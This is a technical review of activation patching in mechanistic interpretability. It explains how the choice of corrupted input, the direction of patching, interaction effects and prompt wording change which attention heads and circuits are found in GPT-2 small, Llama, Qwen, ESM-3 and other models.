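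Replacing S1 and the indirect object changes the names in the opening clause and also removes the repetition, since "John" now occurs once. The outputs of the duplicate token, induction and S-inhibition heads should all change, yet none of these heads scores. Restoring a clean S-inhibition output steers the name movers' attention away from "John" and from the position where he first appeared. In the corrupted prompt "Alice" is in that position, so the name movers attend more to "Bob". They may also attend a little less to "John", but they cannot copy "Mary", because the word is not in the prompt. A name mover's clean output already contains "Mary" and adds it directly to the logits, while the negative name movers' clean outputs lower the "Mary" logit.

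In Nanda's approximation, a patching score is the difference in an activation between the two prompts multiplied by the output metric's sensitivity to that activation. Under the S1 and indirect object replacement, the S-inhibition heads appear near zero on the plot because the metric is almost insensitive to their activations, even though those activations change substantially. Under the S2 replacement, a previous token head also appears near zero, but the reason is that its activation barely changes.

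By the same reasoning, noising should give a different list. If a researcher patches an S-inhibition output from "Alice and Bob [...], John" into the clean run, "Mary" is still available to copy, but the name movers lose the signal about the repeated name and should divide their attention between John and Mary. Wang and colleagues patched in this direction, using activations from prompts with three random names, and did identify the S-inhibition heads. Zhang and Nanda only patched clean activations into corrupted runs, and they leave comparing the two directions to future work.

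They recommend corrupting different tokens wherever a task allows it, since this may uncover more of a circuit. It helps, but the two replacements together still detect only nine of the 26 heads. Neither replacement detects any duplicate token heads, previous token heads or backup name movers.

### Moving the letter or the content of an answer

In a multiple-choice question, a researcher can swap either the letters of the options or their contents. Suppose the options begin "(A) white, (B) grey" and white is right. Swapping the letters gives "(B) white, (A) grey", and swapping the contents gives "(A) grey, (B) white". Either swap changes the correct output from A to B. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes counterfactuals with different answer letters and with a different answer order, as well as others that change the meaning of the question and may or may not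 change the right answer. It fixes the pairing of questions and counterfactuals so that it tests every method on the same pairs.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, patched the residual stream of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B at the line break after each option, under both swaps. Because the swap changes positions, they tried inserting clean activations both after the option with the same content and after the option with the same letter. They did this for the right answer and for the option it had traded places with. They scored recovery on the usual scale but used only the logit of the original answer.

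| What the corrupted prompt swaps | Patch inserted at the option with the same | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | content | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Letters | letter | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Contents | content | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Contents | letter | 0.18 | 0.91 |

In Llama, it makes little difference where the patch goes when letters are swapped, but inserting the patch by letter recovers only 0.18 when contents are swapped, down from 0.94. The clean prompts, the patched site and the rule for placing the patch are the same in both cases, so the drop comes from the corrupted input alone. A researcher who tested only the letter swap would conclude that the state after an option can be moved freely. In Qwen, the score for the same comparison rises from 0.72 to 0.91. Wong and colleagues write that matching by content works substantially better under the content swap, which holds for Llama,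 but in Qwen matching by letter scores higher.

Wong and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a classifier that reads a single direction in the residual stream, to predict whether an option is the right one, and patched only the value along that direction. When matched by letter, this patch recovered 0.87 (letters swapped) and 0.75 (contents swapped) in Llama, and 0.45 and 0.38 in Qwen. When matched by content, it recovered little or nothing (−0.01 and −0.28 in Llama, 0.05 and 0.00 in Qwen). They infer that the line breaks hold a component tied to the letter.

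The zero-difference rule gives a simpler explanation. White is the right answer in both prompts, so a direction that encodes "this option is right" should have nearly the same value after "white" in both runs, and copying it between runs changes almost nothing. Matching by letter instead moves that value from white to grey, and the model's answer changes to grey. A direction that encodes correctness without encoding any letter would therefore produce the same pattern of scores.

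The two swaps agree much better at the end of the prompt. Wong and colleagues trained a second probe to tell which of the four options wins and patched the small subspace it reads, at several tokens after the last option. Under either swap, the patch had a negligible effect at the line break that ends the options and at the word "Answer", but the effect rose sharply at the opening bracket just before the answer letter. Both swaps change the letter the model should output, so an activation that encodes the letter differs between the runs under either swap.

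They also conclude from that probe that the models first pick a winning option and only later attach a letter to it. When they reassigned the letters at random without retraining the probe, its middle-layer reading at the end of the options still matched the position of the winning content, not the new letter. Near the answer, it matched the new letter instead.

Wong and colleagues did not patch individual heads, but they cite two earlier studies that examined them. Lieberum and colleagues described heads that attend from the last token to the correct letter, and Wiegreffe and colleagues found heads in the middle layers that help predict it. Wong and colleagues object that both studies mainly intervened at the last token and so may have missed a decision the model had already made.

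Models that judge images and text together show the same split between early and late sites. Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, asked three such models whether a combination of image and prompt was safe. In 57 pairs they changed one word, for instance asking whether one can stand "behind" or "beyond" a railing, and in 60 other pairs they changed part of the picture and kept the prompt. In the early layers a patch worked at whatever they had changed, the word in one set and the edited region of the image in the other. Later, patching the final token took over. They recorded the first layer at which that patch recovered more than half of the gap between the two verdicts:

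| Model (number of layers) | Word changed | Image changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (64) | 45 | 44 |
| InternVL3-8B (28) | 19 | 18 |
| Gemma-3-12B (48) | 26 | 26 |

The agreement is close, although this comparison is looser than the ones above because the two sets contain different examples. It also rests on few pairs, 15 to 36 per entry, because they kept only those in which a model judged both prompts correctly. For the word changes, the two prompts also had to differ at a single token under the models' tokenizers.

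### Changing the whole contrast set

Some methods compare two collections of prompts instead of matched pairs, and the second collection can differ entirely from the first. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) look for circuits they can use to steer a model, which means adding vectors to its residual stream to weaken a behaviour. They do not patch activations. They take features from sparse autoencoders and connect a feature in one layer to a feature in the next layer they cover if both are active on the same prompt and have similar directions in the residual stream. They keep the connections that appear clearly more often on prompts that show the behaviour than on contrast prompts. The steering vector for a layer is the average direction of its remaining features. Their results therefore concern contrast sets in general and are not patching scores, but both methods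 subtract one set of prompts from another.

One experiment held the target prompts fixed and varied only the contrast set, to test how much the contrast prompts matter. It used Gemma-2-2B and two behaviours. For toxicity, the target prompts were text from the web that tends to lead to toxic output. For sycophancy, the prompts were multiple-choice questions in which a fictional person states an opinion that the model may echo. The experiment measured the share of edges that each new circuit had in common with the original, the cosine similarity between the steering vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones), and how much steering reduced the behaviour. A last condition divided the prompts again at random, which also changed the targets.

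| Contrast set | Toxicity: edges shared | Vector similarity | Reduction | Sycophancy: edges shared | Vector similarity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.167 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.070 |
| New draw, same domain | 0.818 | 0.944 | 0.191 | 0.200 | 0.446 | 0.014 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.364 | 0.646 | 0.170 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| OpenWebText (web pages) | 0.071 | 0.601 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.350 | 0.000 |
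| Random new split | 0.429 | 0.827 | 0.175 | 0.224 | 0.767 | 0.073 |

For toxicity, the circuit found against ordinary web pages shares 7% of its edges with the original, compared with 43% for a random new split, so sampling noise does not account for the change. Steering still works, though less well. Saadatinia and colleagues point out that the vectors are more stable than the edges, because averaging over many features hides which ones were included. However, some of the vectors' 0.60 similarity comes from the method itself, since the sycophancy vectors reach 0.33 to 0.35 without sharing any edges or affecting the behaviour.

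For sycophancy, the result disappeared when the contrast was unrelated text. Saadatinia and colleagues attribute this to format. The sycophancy prompts are all multiple-choice questions and Wikipedia articles are not, so the subtraction cannot separate features of sycophancy from features of multiple-choice questions. The original contrast prompts are also multiple-choice questions, so the format cancels out. Ordinary text is rarely toxic, so subtracting unrelated text from toxic prompts still leaves much of the toxicity signal.

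Format cannot be the whole explanation. A new draw of contrast prompts from the same domain, which should have the right format, produced a circuit that shared 20% of its edges with the original, and the reduction in sycophancy was only 0.014, a fifth of the original effect. The circuit from the random new split shared about as many edges (22%) but kept the full effect. Because there were only two random splits and the original effect was small, it is hard to say whether the sycophancy circuit depends on something particular to the original contrast prompts or is fragile.

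### Four corruptions that largely agree

In all these cases, changing the corrupted or contrasting input in effect changes the question being asked. If this is right, different corruptions that alter the same property should lead to much the same circuit. We can check this with a study of a protein model.

Protein language models treat amino acids as tokens and learn to predict hidden ones. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, studied sequences in which one segment occurs twice, either exactly or with some mutations. They hid one amino acid in one copy, and the model, ESM-3, recovered it using the other copy 99.0% of the time for exact repeats in natural proteins and 79.0% for mutated ones.

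Their corruptions all altered the copy that the model has to consult and left the copy with the hidden amino acid intact. They compared four of them in detail:

- replacing every amino acid with the one that evolution most readily exchanges for it, according to a standard table called BLOSUM62
- replacing half of the amino acids with their least likely substitutes
- shuffling the segment
- replacing every amino acid with a mask token

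To find a circuit, they used a gradient method to estimate the effect of patching each attention head and MLP layer, then ranked the components by that estimate. They kept the smallest top-ranked set that preserved 85% of the model's performance when every other component received its activation from the corrupted run. The fraction of performance preserved is the circuit's faithfulness.

They compared the resulting circuits in two ways. The first was recall, the share of one circuit's components that another circuit also contains. The circuit found with the closest substitutes lay largely inside the circuits found with the other corruptions, especially for mutated repeats. It was also the smallest, although for exact repeats the least likely substitutes gave circuits of comparable size. The second was cross-counterfactual faithfulness, which tests a circuit found with one corruption by filling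 in the remaining components with activations from another. The scores were comparable across all the combinations, and the small circuits remained highly faithful even under corruptions that tend to produce large ones.

Pomerants and colleagues found that 83.29% of the individual neurons selected with the closest substitutes also appeared with shuffling. The figure was 73.5% for neurons that respond to biological properties, such as a group of chemically similar amino acids, so these depend somewhat more on the corruption than the rest. The overall agreement is still high given how noisy the selection is. When the researchers repeated the search five times with the same corruption and fresh samples, only 3,394 of the 9,461 neurons found in any run appeared in at least four.

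Some overlap between the circuits was inevitable. The circuit for mutated repeats contains about 158 heads and 46 MLP layers, nearly all the MLP layers in the model. Almost any other circuit for this task would also include those layers, which make up between a fifth and a quarter of the circuit's components. Pomerants and colleagues also kept only sequences on which the corruption changed the model's prediction. This is sensible, since otherwise there is nothing to restore, but it makes the corruptions' effects more alike than they would be on an unfiltered sample.

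Even so, this agreement is expected if the altered property decides the result, because all four corruptions remove the copy from which the model reads the answer. They differ in what else they remove. The closest substitutes preserve the chemical character of the segment, so a component that responds only to that character changes little and tends to drop out, while mask tokens remove the character too. This would explain why the closest substitutes give the smallest circuit. Pomerants and colleagues prefer the explanation that this corruption ranks the relevant components better. The cross-counterfactual scores support them, since a circuit that lacked necessary parts should have done badly when the masks removed more information.

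The protein experiment could not have produced a disagreement like the one in GPT-2 small, because the corruptions in ESM-3 alter only the source of the answer. In GPT-2 small, replacing S2 and replacing the opening names alter different steps of the same lookup. S2 determines which name the model should avoid, and the opening clause supplies the names it can copy. In ESM-3, the equivalent of replacing S2 would be changing the amino acids around the hidden one, which the model presumably uses to find the matching place in the other copy. That might reveal different heads, perhaps more of those that attend to neighbouring positions. Agreement among several corruptions is therefore good evidence that a circuit does not depend on the details of any one of them, but it is little evidence about steps that none of them changes.

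## How the distance between the two inputs alters a component's score

Wang and colleagues patched corrupted activations into clean runs, while Zhang and Nanda patched clean activations into corrupted runs, and the two studies found different heads for the same behaviour. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two directions measure different quantities. The gap between these quantities can widen as the clean and corrupted inputs move further apart. The choice of corrupted input therefore affects both a component's score and how much that score depends on the direction of patching.

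### Two scores from four runs

An attention head adds its output, *m*, to the residual stream. There it joins everything that reaches the same point by other routes, *b*, which includes the stream from earlier layers and the outputs of the other heads in the layer. The later layers turn *m* and *b* together into an output such as the logit difference, written *Y*(*m*, *b*). If the corrupted input produces *m*′ and *b*′ instead, there are four possible runs:

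| Run | Head's output | Everything else | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | *Y*(*m*, *b*) |
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | *Y*(*m*′, *b*′) |
| Denoising patch | clean | corrupted | *Y*(*m*, *b*′) |
| Noising patch | corrupted | clean | *Y*(*m*′, *b*) |

Vaidvanathan and colleagues take their names for the denoising and noising scores from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. There the denoising score is the pure indirect effect (PIE) and the noising score is the natural indirect effect (NIE):

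$$\text{PIE} = Y(m, b') - Y(m', b') \qquad \text{NIE} = Y(m, b) - Y(m', b)$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives the interaction effect, INT:

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(m, b) - Y(m', b) - Y(m, b') + Y(m', b')$$

Hence NIE = PIE + INT. A positive INT means that the head contributes more to the right answer when the rest of the network is in its clean state, and a negative INT means it contributes less. All three are differences in logits. Dividing them by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs would put them on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

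Changing the corrupted input can change a component's denoising score even when the model's computation stays the same. Suppose the output is *m* × *b*, and *m* and *b* are both 1 on the clean input. If the corrupted input sets both to 0, denoising *m* gives 1 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0, so *m* appears useless, while noising *m* gives 1 × 1 − 0 × 1 = 1, so *m* appears to carry the whole behaviour. If the corrupted input sets *m* to 0 but leaves *b* at 1, both scores are 1 and INT is 0. If it sets *m* to 0 and *b* to 0.5, the denoising score is 0.5 and the noising score is 1.

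### AND and OR

With values of 0 and 1, the product is an AND gate. Heimersheim and Nanda had already used AND and OR gates to explain why the two directions of patching disagree. If a component needs both A and B, as in an AND gate, corrupting either one in the clean run (noising) breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one in the corrupted run (denoising) does nothing, because the other is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, as in an OR gate, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect, because the other is still intact.

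The four-run formula gives the same result and also covers corrupted inputs that leave *b* unchanged:

| Output rule | PIE, both changed | NIE, both changed | INT, both changed | Either score, only *m* changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m* + *b* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *m* AND *b* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *m* OR *b* | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

When only *m* changes, the two directions always give the same score, but that score isn't necessarily informative. The AND row becomes identical to the sum row, which hides the dependence on *b*. In the OR row, *m* scores 0 in both directions because *b* is still present and produces the output on its own.

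Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present. If the corrupted input consists of random words, noising detects the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising detects only the neuron, because restoring "Nobel" doesn't help while "Peace" is missing. They suggest also using corrupted inputs that replace only one of the two words. If only "Nobel" is replaced, denoising the head should also restore the answer.

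They also recommend narrow prompt changes for exploration, partly because these make denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive. In the formula, a narrow change shrinks INT and brings the two scores closer together.

Whether a gate is an AND or an OR also depends on which input the researcher calls clean. With symmetric token replacement, either prompt could be the clean one. Swapping them, along with the right and wrong answers, turns the denoising score into the noising score and an AND into an OR. Both scores measure the head's effect while the rest of the network is in a particular state, corrupted for denoising and clean for noising, so the word "pure" does not mean that denoising measures the head by itself.

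### A limit on the interaction

The noising score is the change in output as the head's activation moves from its corrupted to its clean value while everything else is clean. The denoising score is the change over the same move while everything else is corrupted. The two can differ only if changing *b* alters how steeply the output responds to *m*, which means that the function from the residual stream to the output must be curved. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

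$$|\text{INT}| \le \|m - m'\| \cdot \|b - b'\| \cdot \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

The limit on the interaction is the product of three factors. The first is how far the head's output moves between the two inputs, and the second is how far everything else moves. The third is the greatest curvature, over the region between the four runs, of Ψ, the function that the later layers compute from the residual stream. If any factor is zero, there is no interaction. In the toy product, the curvature is 1 everywhere and the interaction equals the limit, (*m* − *m*′) × (*b* − *b*′).

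The proof covers changes of any size, but it gives only an upper limit. A distant corrupted input therefore allows a large interaction without guaranteeing one. For example, three heads in the last layer of GPT-2 small (11.2, 11.9 and 11.10) have interactions of only 0.002, 0.015 and 0.021 logits under the pABC corruption, which replaces all three names. Head 11.10 still has a large effect, lowering the logit difference by more than 0.8 in either direction of patching. Only one MLP layer, a normalisation step and the conversion to logits come after these heads, so the remaining computation probably has little curvature.

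Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested the role of distance by gradually moving the activations of six circuit heads towards their values on the other input. The interaction changed linearly with distance, with a negative slope for head 9.9 and a positive one for head 8.6. This supports the formula for the first factor, but the experiment did not compare a graded series of prompts.

They also found very little interaction in models built with Tracr, a compiler that turns hand-written programs into transformer weights. Some interpretability benchmarks use such models, so a method could score well on them without showing that it can handle the interactions in trained networks.

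### How far the two rankings diverge

In trained models, Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched the attention heads in both directions and averaged each head's effect over many prompts. They then compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the heads in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Their results for small models, GPT-2 small among them, include:

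| Task | Corrupted input | Rank correlation of PIE and NIE |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word changed between singular and plural | 0.989 |
| Indirect object identification | names swapped | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | last two digits of the year changed to 01 | 0.517 |
| Indirect object identification | pABC | 0.509 |

The two IOI rows are the most useful comparison because they differ only in the corrupted input. With swapped names, patching in either direction would give nearly the same ranking, but with pABC the ranking depends heavily on the direction.

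Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that the rankings agree more closely when the two prompts are closer in meaning. Vig and colleagues had earlier studied gender bias by swapping one profession for another, found roughly additive effects, and argued that interactions could be ignored. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain that the effects looked additive because the prompts were so similar.

The greater-than task fits this pattern less well. Changing 45 to 01 alters a single two-digit number, about as small an edit as making a noun plural, yet the correlation is as low as for pABC, which changes three names. The formula depends on the distance between activations, which the number of changed words predicts poorly. Gaussian noise changes no words but can move the activations a long way, an effect separate from the unnatural states it produces.

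These correlations cover all of a model's heads. Most heads hardly affect any given task, so their order is close to arbitrary, and a correlation could be low even if the two scores agreed on the few heads that matter. For IOI with pABC, however, the scores disagree on those heads too.

### The name movers and the induction heads

Vaidvanathan and colleagues give both scores for every head in the IOI circuit, averaged over 1,000 pairs of a clean prompt and a pABC prompt from the same template. These are some of the heads, with their ranks among all 144:

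| Head | Class | PIE (rank) | INT | NIE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.0 | name mover | 0.821 (3) | −0.443 | 0.378 (10) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
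| 4.11 | previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Head 9.9 is the most important head in the model by denoising, with an effect more than twice that of the next head, but it ranks twelfth by noising. Head 9.6 falls from second by denoising to third from last by noising, so a researcher who used only noising would mistake this name mover for one of the most harmful heads.

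The structure of the circuit may explain this. A denoising patch puts head 9.9's clean output, which carries "Mary", into a run on a prompt about Alice, Bob and Carol. This raises the logit of "Mary", and little else in the network responds to that name. A noising patch removes the same output from the clean run, where the other name movers and the backup heads can still copy "Mary". The negative name movers also have less to suppress once a name mover is gone.

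*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) measured this last effect separately by removing groups of heads from the IOI circuit, one group at a time and together. Removing the negative name movers alone strongly favours the right name. Removing the name movers as well leaves much less evidence for that name to suppress, and the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by 1.830 logits.

For induction head 5.5, the difference is reversed, and noising gives a higher score than denoising. The head's clean output helps later heads shift attention from "John" to "Mary", but the pABC run contains no "Mary", so restoring that output does not help. Removing it from the clean run causes a loss of 1.082 logits, almost all of which is interaction. The four S-inhibition heads follow the same pattern, with denoising scores between −0.021 and 0.254 and noising scores between 0.505 and 1.214.

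The top three and bottom two heads in the PIE ranking for pABC are the same five heads that Zhang and Nanda detected by denoising. Their corruption replaced S1 and the indirect object, which also removes "Mary" from the prompt.

With swapped names instead of pABC, all four induction heads drop out of the top 26, the size of the published circuit. This seems to conflict with Zhang and Nanda, who detected induction head 5.5 when they replaced S2 with the other name. The difference may come from how the names were swapped. If John and Mary exchange places throughout the prompt, the repeated name is still the first of the two, so a head that signals where that name first appeared has much the same output on both prompts. Replacing only S2 changes which name is repeated, and therefore which position the head should signal.

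### What the sign can and cannot show

Vaidvanathan and colleagues group the circuit heads by the signs of PIE and INT. Heads with a positive PIE and a negative INT, such as the name movers, do a job that other heads can also do. Heads with a PIE near zero and a positive INT, such as 5.5, matter only in combination with others. The negative name movers have a negative PIE and a positive INT, which means they harm the answer and the clean context partly offsets the harm.

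The last pattern fits neither gate. If its positive INT of 10.7 indicated an AND gate, the component would be necessary for producing "Mary", and it is not. So although Heimersheim and Nanda's gates explain well why the two directions differ, the sign of the difference doesn't identify the gate.

The backup name movers are a harder test. They should have a negative INT because they can stand in for the name movers, and five of the eight do. Wang and colleagues had chosen these eight, arbitrarily by their own account, as the heads whose effect exceeded 2% once the name movers were removed. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ran a similar test by patching each backup head together with all three name movers and measuring how much its effect grew.

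| Backup head | INT | Growth in effect when the name movers are patched too |
|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | −0.368 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | −0.146 | 0.017 |
| 10.6 | −0.132 | 0.097 |
| 9.0 | −0.100 | 0.009 |
| 10.2 | −0.074 | 0.260 |
| 11.2 | 0.002 | 0.596 |

The first four heads in the table behave most like name movers, and three of them gain almost nothing. Head 11.2 gains the most, although its INT is indistinguishable from zero. It lowers the logit difference by 0.359 before the name movers are patched, and the gain of 0.596 after patching makes its contribution positive, at about 0.24. INT compares a fully clean context with a fully corrupted one, so it sums the head's interactions with everything that differs between them, and a strong dependence on one group can disappear in the total.

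Researchers can also measure the interaction between two particular heads, but its sign has a different meaning from INT's. The usual pairwise measure is the damage from patching both heads at once minus the sum of the damages from patching each alone. If an output needs both heads, patching one destroys it and patching the other adds no further damage, so the pairwise value is negative while INT is positive. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head have negative values, the strongest being −0.503 for heads 8.6 and 5.5. These heads form a chain in which the earlier ones supply the later ones.

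Redundant components have positive pairwise values. In the greater-than task, patching MLP layer 1 alone lowers the logit difference by 0.374 and patching layer 2 alone lowers it by 0.517, but patching both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the individual effects.

### Remove the interaction or report it

Subtracting INT from a noising score gives the denoising score, so "removing the interaction" is the same as choosing denoising over noising. That choice would remove most of the early heads from the IOI circuit. In the denoising ranking under pABC, 5.5 is the only duplicate token, induction or previous token head in the top 26, with a score of 0.020. Noising alone ranks 9.6 at the bottom and spreads the four backup heads that most resemble name movers over ranks 15 to 128.

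Bringing the inputs closer together also removes the interaction, so the two rankings agree. But as the AND and OR cases show, the experiment can then miss a component's dependence on another component, because it no longer varies the other one. Induction heads, for example, disappear under swapped names. Patching every combination of components would avoid the choice, but the 26 heads of the IOI circuit alone have about 67 million subsets.

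Vaidvanathan and colleagues prefer to keep the interaction and use it as a diagnostic, as epidemiologists do. One study they cite linked drinking alcohol to more infections with the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in younger people and to fewer in older people. An average effect of alcohol would have hidden both results. In a network, a large INT indicates that a head's score depends on the context the corrupted input supplies, and that testing heads one at a time may miss a mechanism.

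This seems the better policy, and it is cheap, because a researcher who has patched in both directions already has all four runs. But the warning works in one direction only. A large INT is a good reason to distrust a single score, while a small one may mean that the head works independently, that the corrupted input hardly changed the rest of the network, or that several interactions cancelled, as they may have for 11.2. (Two variables that share one activation can interact in the same way.)

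Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort a circuit's connections into gates by running an existing search method once with noising and once with denoising. Connections that only noising finds count as AND, those that only denoising finds count as OR, and those that both find count as ADDER, their name for a plain sum. The two searches must return about the same number of connections, or some sums will be mislabelled as AND or OR.

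The AND and OR labels were checked on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections that lead to the same component. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one OR connection did little. OR connections mostly came from heads of the same class, and AND connections from heads with different functions, as one would expect if OR connections are redundant and AND connections cooperate.

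Across three tasks, removing the combined circuit hurt the model's performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, so the combined search had found more of the parts that matter. But the combined circuit on its own reproduced the behaviour only about as well as the noising circuit, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better. Their labels also depend on the one corrupted input they used for each task. For IOI, they replaced S2 with a third name such as "Alice". If a corruption changed only one input of an AND gate, the same connection would count as ADDER.

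### Beyond one circuit

IOI is an unusually favourable case for interpreting INT because Wang and colleagues had already grouped the heads by function and knocked out whole groups together, so the signs of INT could be checked against their results. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that few other circuits have been studied this way, and that in a model whose functions are spread over many components, an interaction would mix several relationships and be hard to interpret. Even within IOI, the denoising score for 22 of the 26 circuit heads varies between prompts by more than its own average size.

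The evidence that head effects don't add up is better for other models. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) rank heads by how much the effect of removing them grows once a known set of heads is gone. They prove that measurements on the intact model alone can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

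Gong and colleagues' ranking placed a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. This result is more favourable to the backup heads than the growth figures above, but it reflects changes in the whole output distribution, while the growth figures cover only the logit difference.

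Gong and colleagues then applied the method to eight models outside the GPT-2 family. In all eight, adding the heads it selected completed a circuit better than adding the same number of random heads. These experiments removed components without using a corrupted prompt, so they show that interactions between components are widespread but not how those interactions change with the choice of input. The evidence on how they change still comes mainly from a few small models, and the head-by-head evidence comes from a single circuit in GPT-2 small.

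## Different wordings and token choices for the same task

The experiments so far kept the clean prompts fixed, or nearly so, and changed the corrupted ones. But researchers also choose the clean prompts, and most tasks allow many wordings. Wang and colleagues described a single circuit for all 15 of their IOI templates, which assumes that GPT-2 small handles every template the same way. Later studies searched for separate circuits for each wording, or even each prompt, and often found that they shared few connections.

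A model may use different mechanisms for different wordings, or it may use one mechanism with redundant connections, from which the search keeps a different subset each time. Low overlap between the circuits isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct, because either could produce it.

### Counting the connections two circuits share

These studies describe a circuit by its edges, each of which runs from one component to a later component that reads its output from the residual stream. To compare two circuits, researchers use the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them:

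$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose two circuits have 100 edges each and share 50. Together they contain 150 different edges, so the index is 50/150, or 0.33, although each circuit contains half of the other's edges. If one circuit has 100 edges and the other has 50, all of which are in the first, the index is only 0.5. Larger circuits also overlap more by chance. The expected index for two random circuits is about 0.026 if each keeps 5% of a network's edges, and about 0.11 if each keeps 20%.

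### Fresh samples and paraphrases

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a widely used method for finding circuits, refines Nanda's gradient estimate of patching effects. It moves the input embeddings in a straight line from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in *K* equal steps and measures the gradient at each step. An edge's score is the total change in its activation multiplied by the average gradient.

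Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, analysed how much discovered circuits vary. According to the summary by Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, they found that a fresh sample of prompts from the same distribution can produce a significantly different circuit. They also found that paraphrasing the clean and corrupted prompts can produce a dramatically different one, even when a person would say the task has not changed.

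Wu and colleagues trace the first kind of variation partly to the estimate itself. They propose a replacement, CEAP, which weights each step's gradient by how far the activation moved during that step. With *a* for the activation and *g* for the gradient at step *k*, the two scores are

$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a_K - a_0) \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

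A small example adapted from the paper shows how CEAP and EAP-IG can rank edges differently. Over three steps, one edge's activation changes by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, while the gradient is 1, 0 and 1. The middle change has no effect on the output, so the edge's true contribution is 2/3, which is the score CEAP gives. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9. A second edge's activation changes by 1 in every step with a constant gradient of 1/3, and both methods correctly give it a score of 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the weaker edge above the stronger one.

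To test CEAP, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task and compared the circuits that each method found in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. The overlap between samples was higher with CEAP than with EAP-IG, or equal. Some of the variation under resampling is therefore an artefact of the scoring method. However, CEAP does not remove the variation under paraphrase.

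### Agreement prompts that fall into two groups

In subject-verb agreement, "The book on the table" calls for a singular verb and "The books on the table" for a plural one. The corrupted prompt swaps a singular subject for a plural one, or the reverse. Wu and colleagues used fifteen sentence patterns, each with a singular and a plural version. They used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts in different templates. They defined a circuit's unfaithfulness as its distance from a perfect faithfulness score of 1, and chose a circuit size at which the average unfaithfulness over all prompts fell below 0.2.

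The prompts split into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them. Wu and colleagues found the same two groups when they compared the rankings of all edges for each prompt, so the split does not depend on the cutoff for including an edge in a circuit.

The position of the noun that changes between the clean and corrupted prompts may explain the split. In six of the fifteen templates, that noun is the last word, as in "The teachers the parent", where the next verb belongs to "parent". The information about grammatical number is therefore at the position where the model predicts the verb. In the other nine, the noun comes earlier, as in "The senators like to watch television shows and", and attention heads have to carry its number forward. By the zero-difference rule, the edges that carry it cannot score on prompts that differ only in their last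 word. This is a guess, because it assumes that the two groups divide by the position of the changed noun. If they do, a new template changes both the wording and the position of the difference that patching traces.

Wu and colleagues report the same dependence on templates for IOI and the greater-than task, in both Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small. They base this on plots and give no summary numbers for these tasks in the text. The IOI prompts used seven sentence patterns in two name orders, and every corrupted prompt replaced the second mention of the subject's name with a third name. The circuits for GPT-2 small are hard to interpret because their average unfaithfulness stayed above 0.2 even with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the network. The appendix shows only one wording for greater-than, in which something "lasted from the year" 13-something to another year, so it is unclear how much the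 wording varied.

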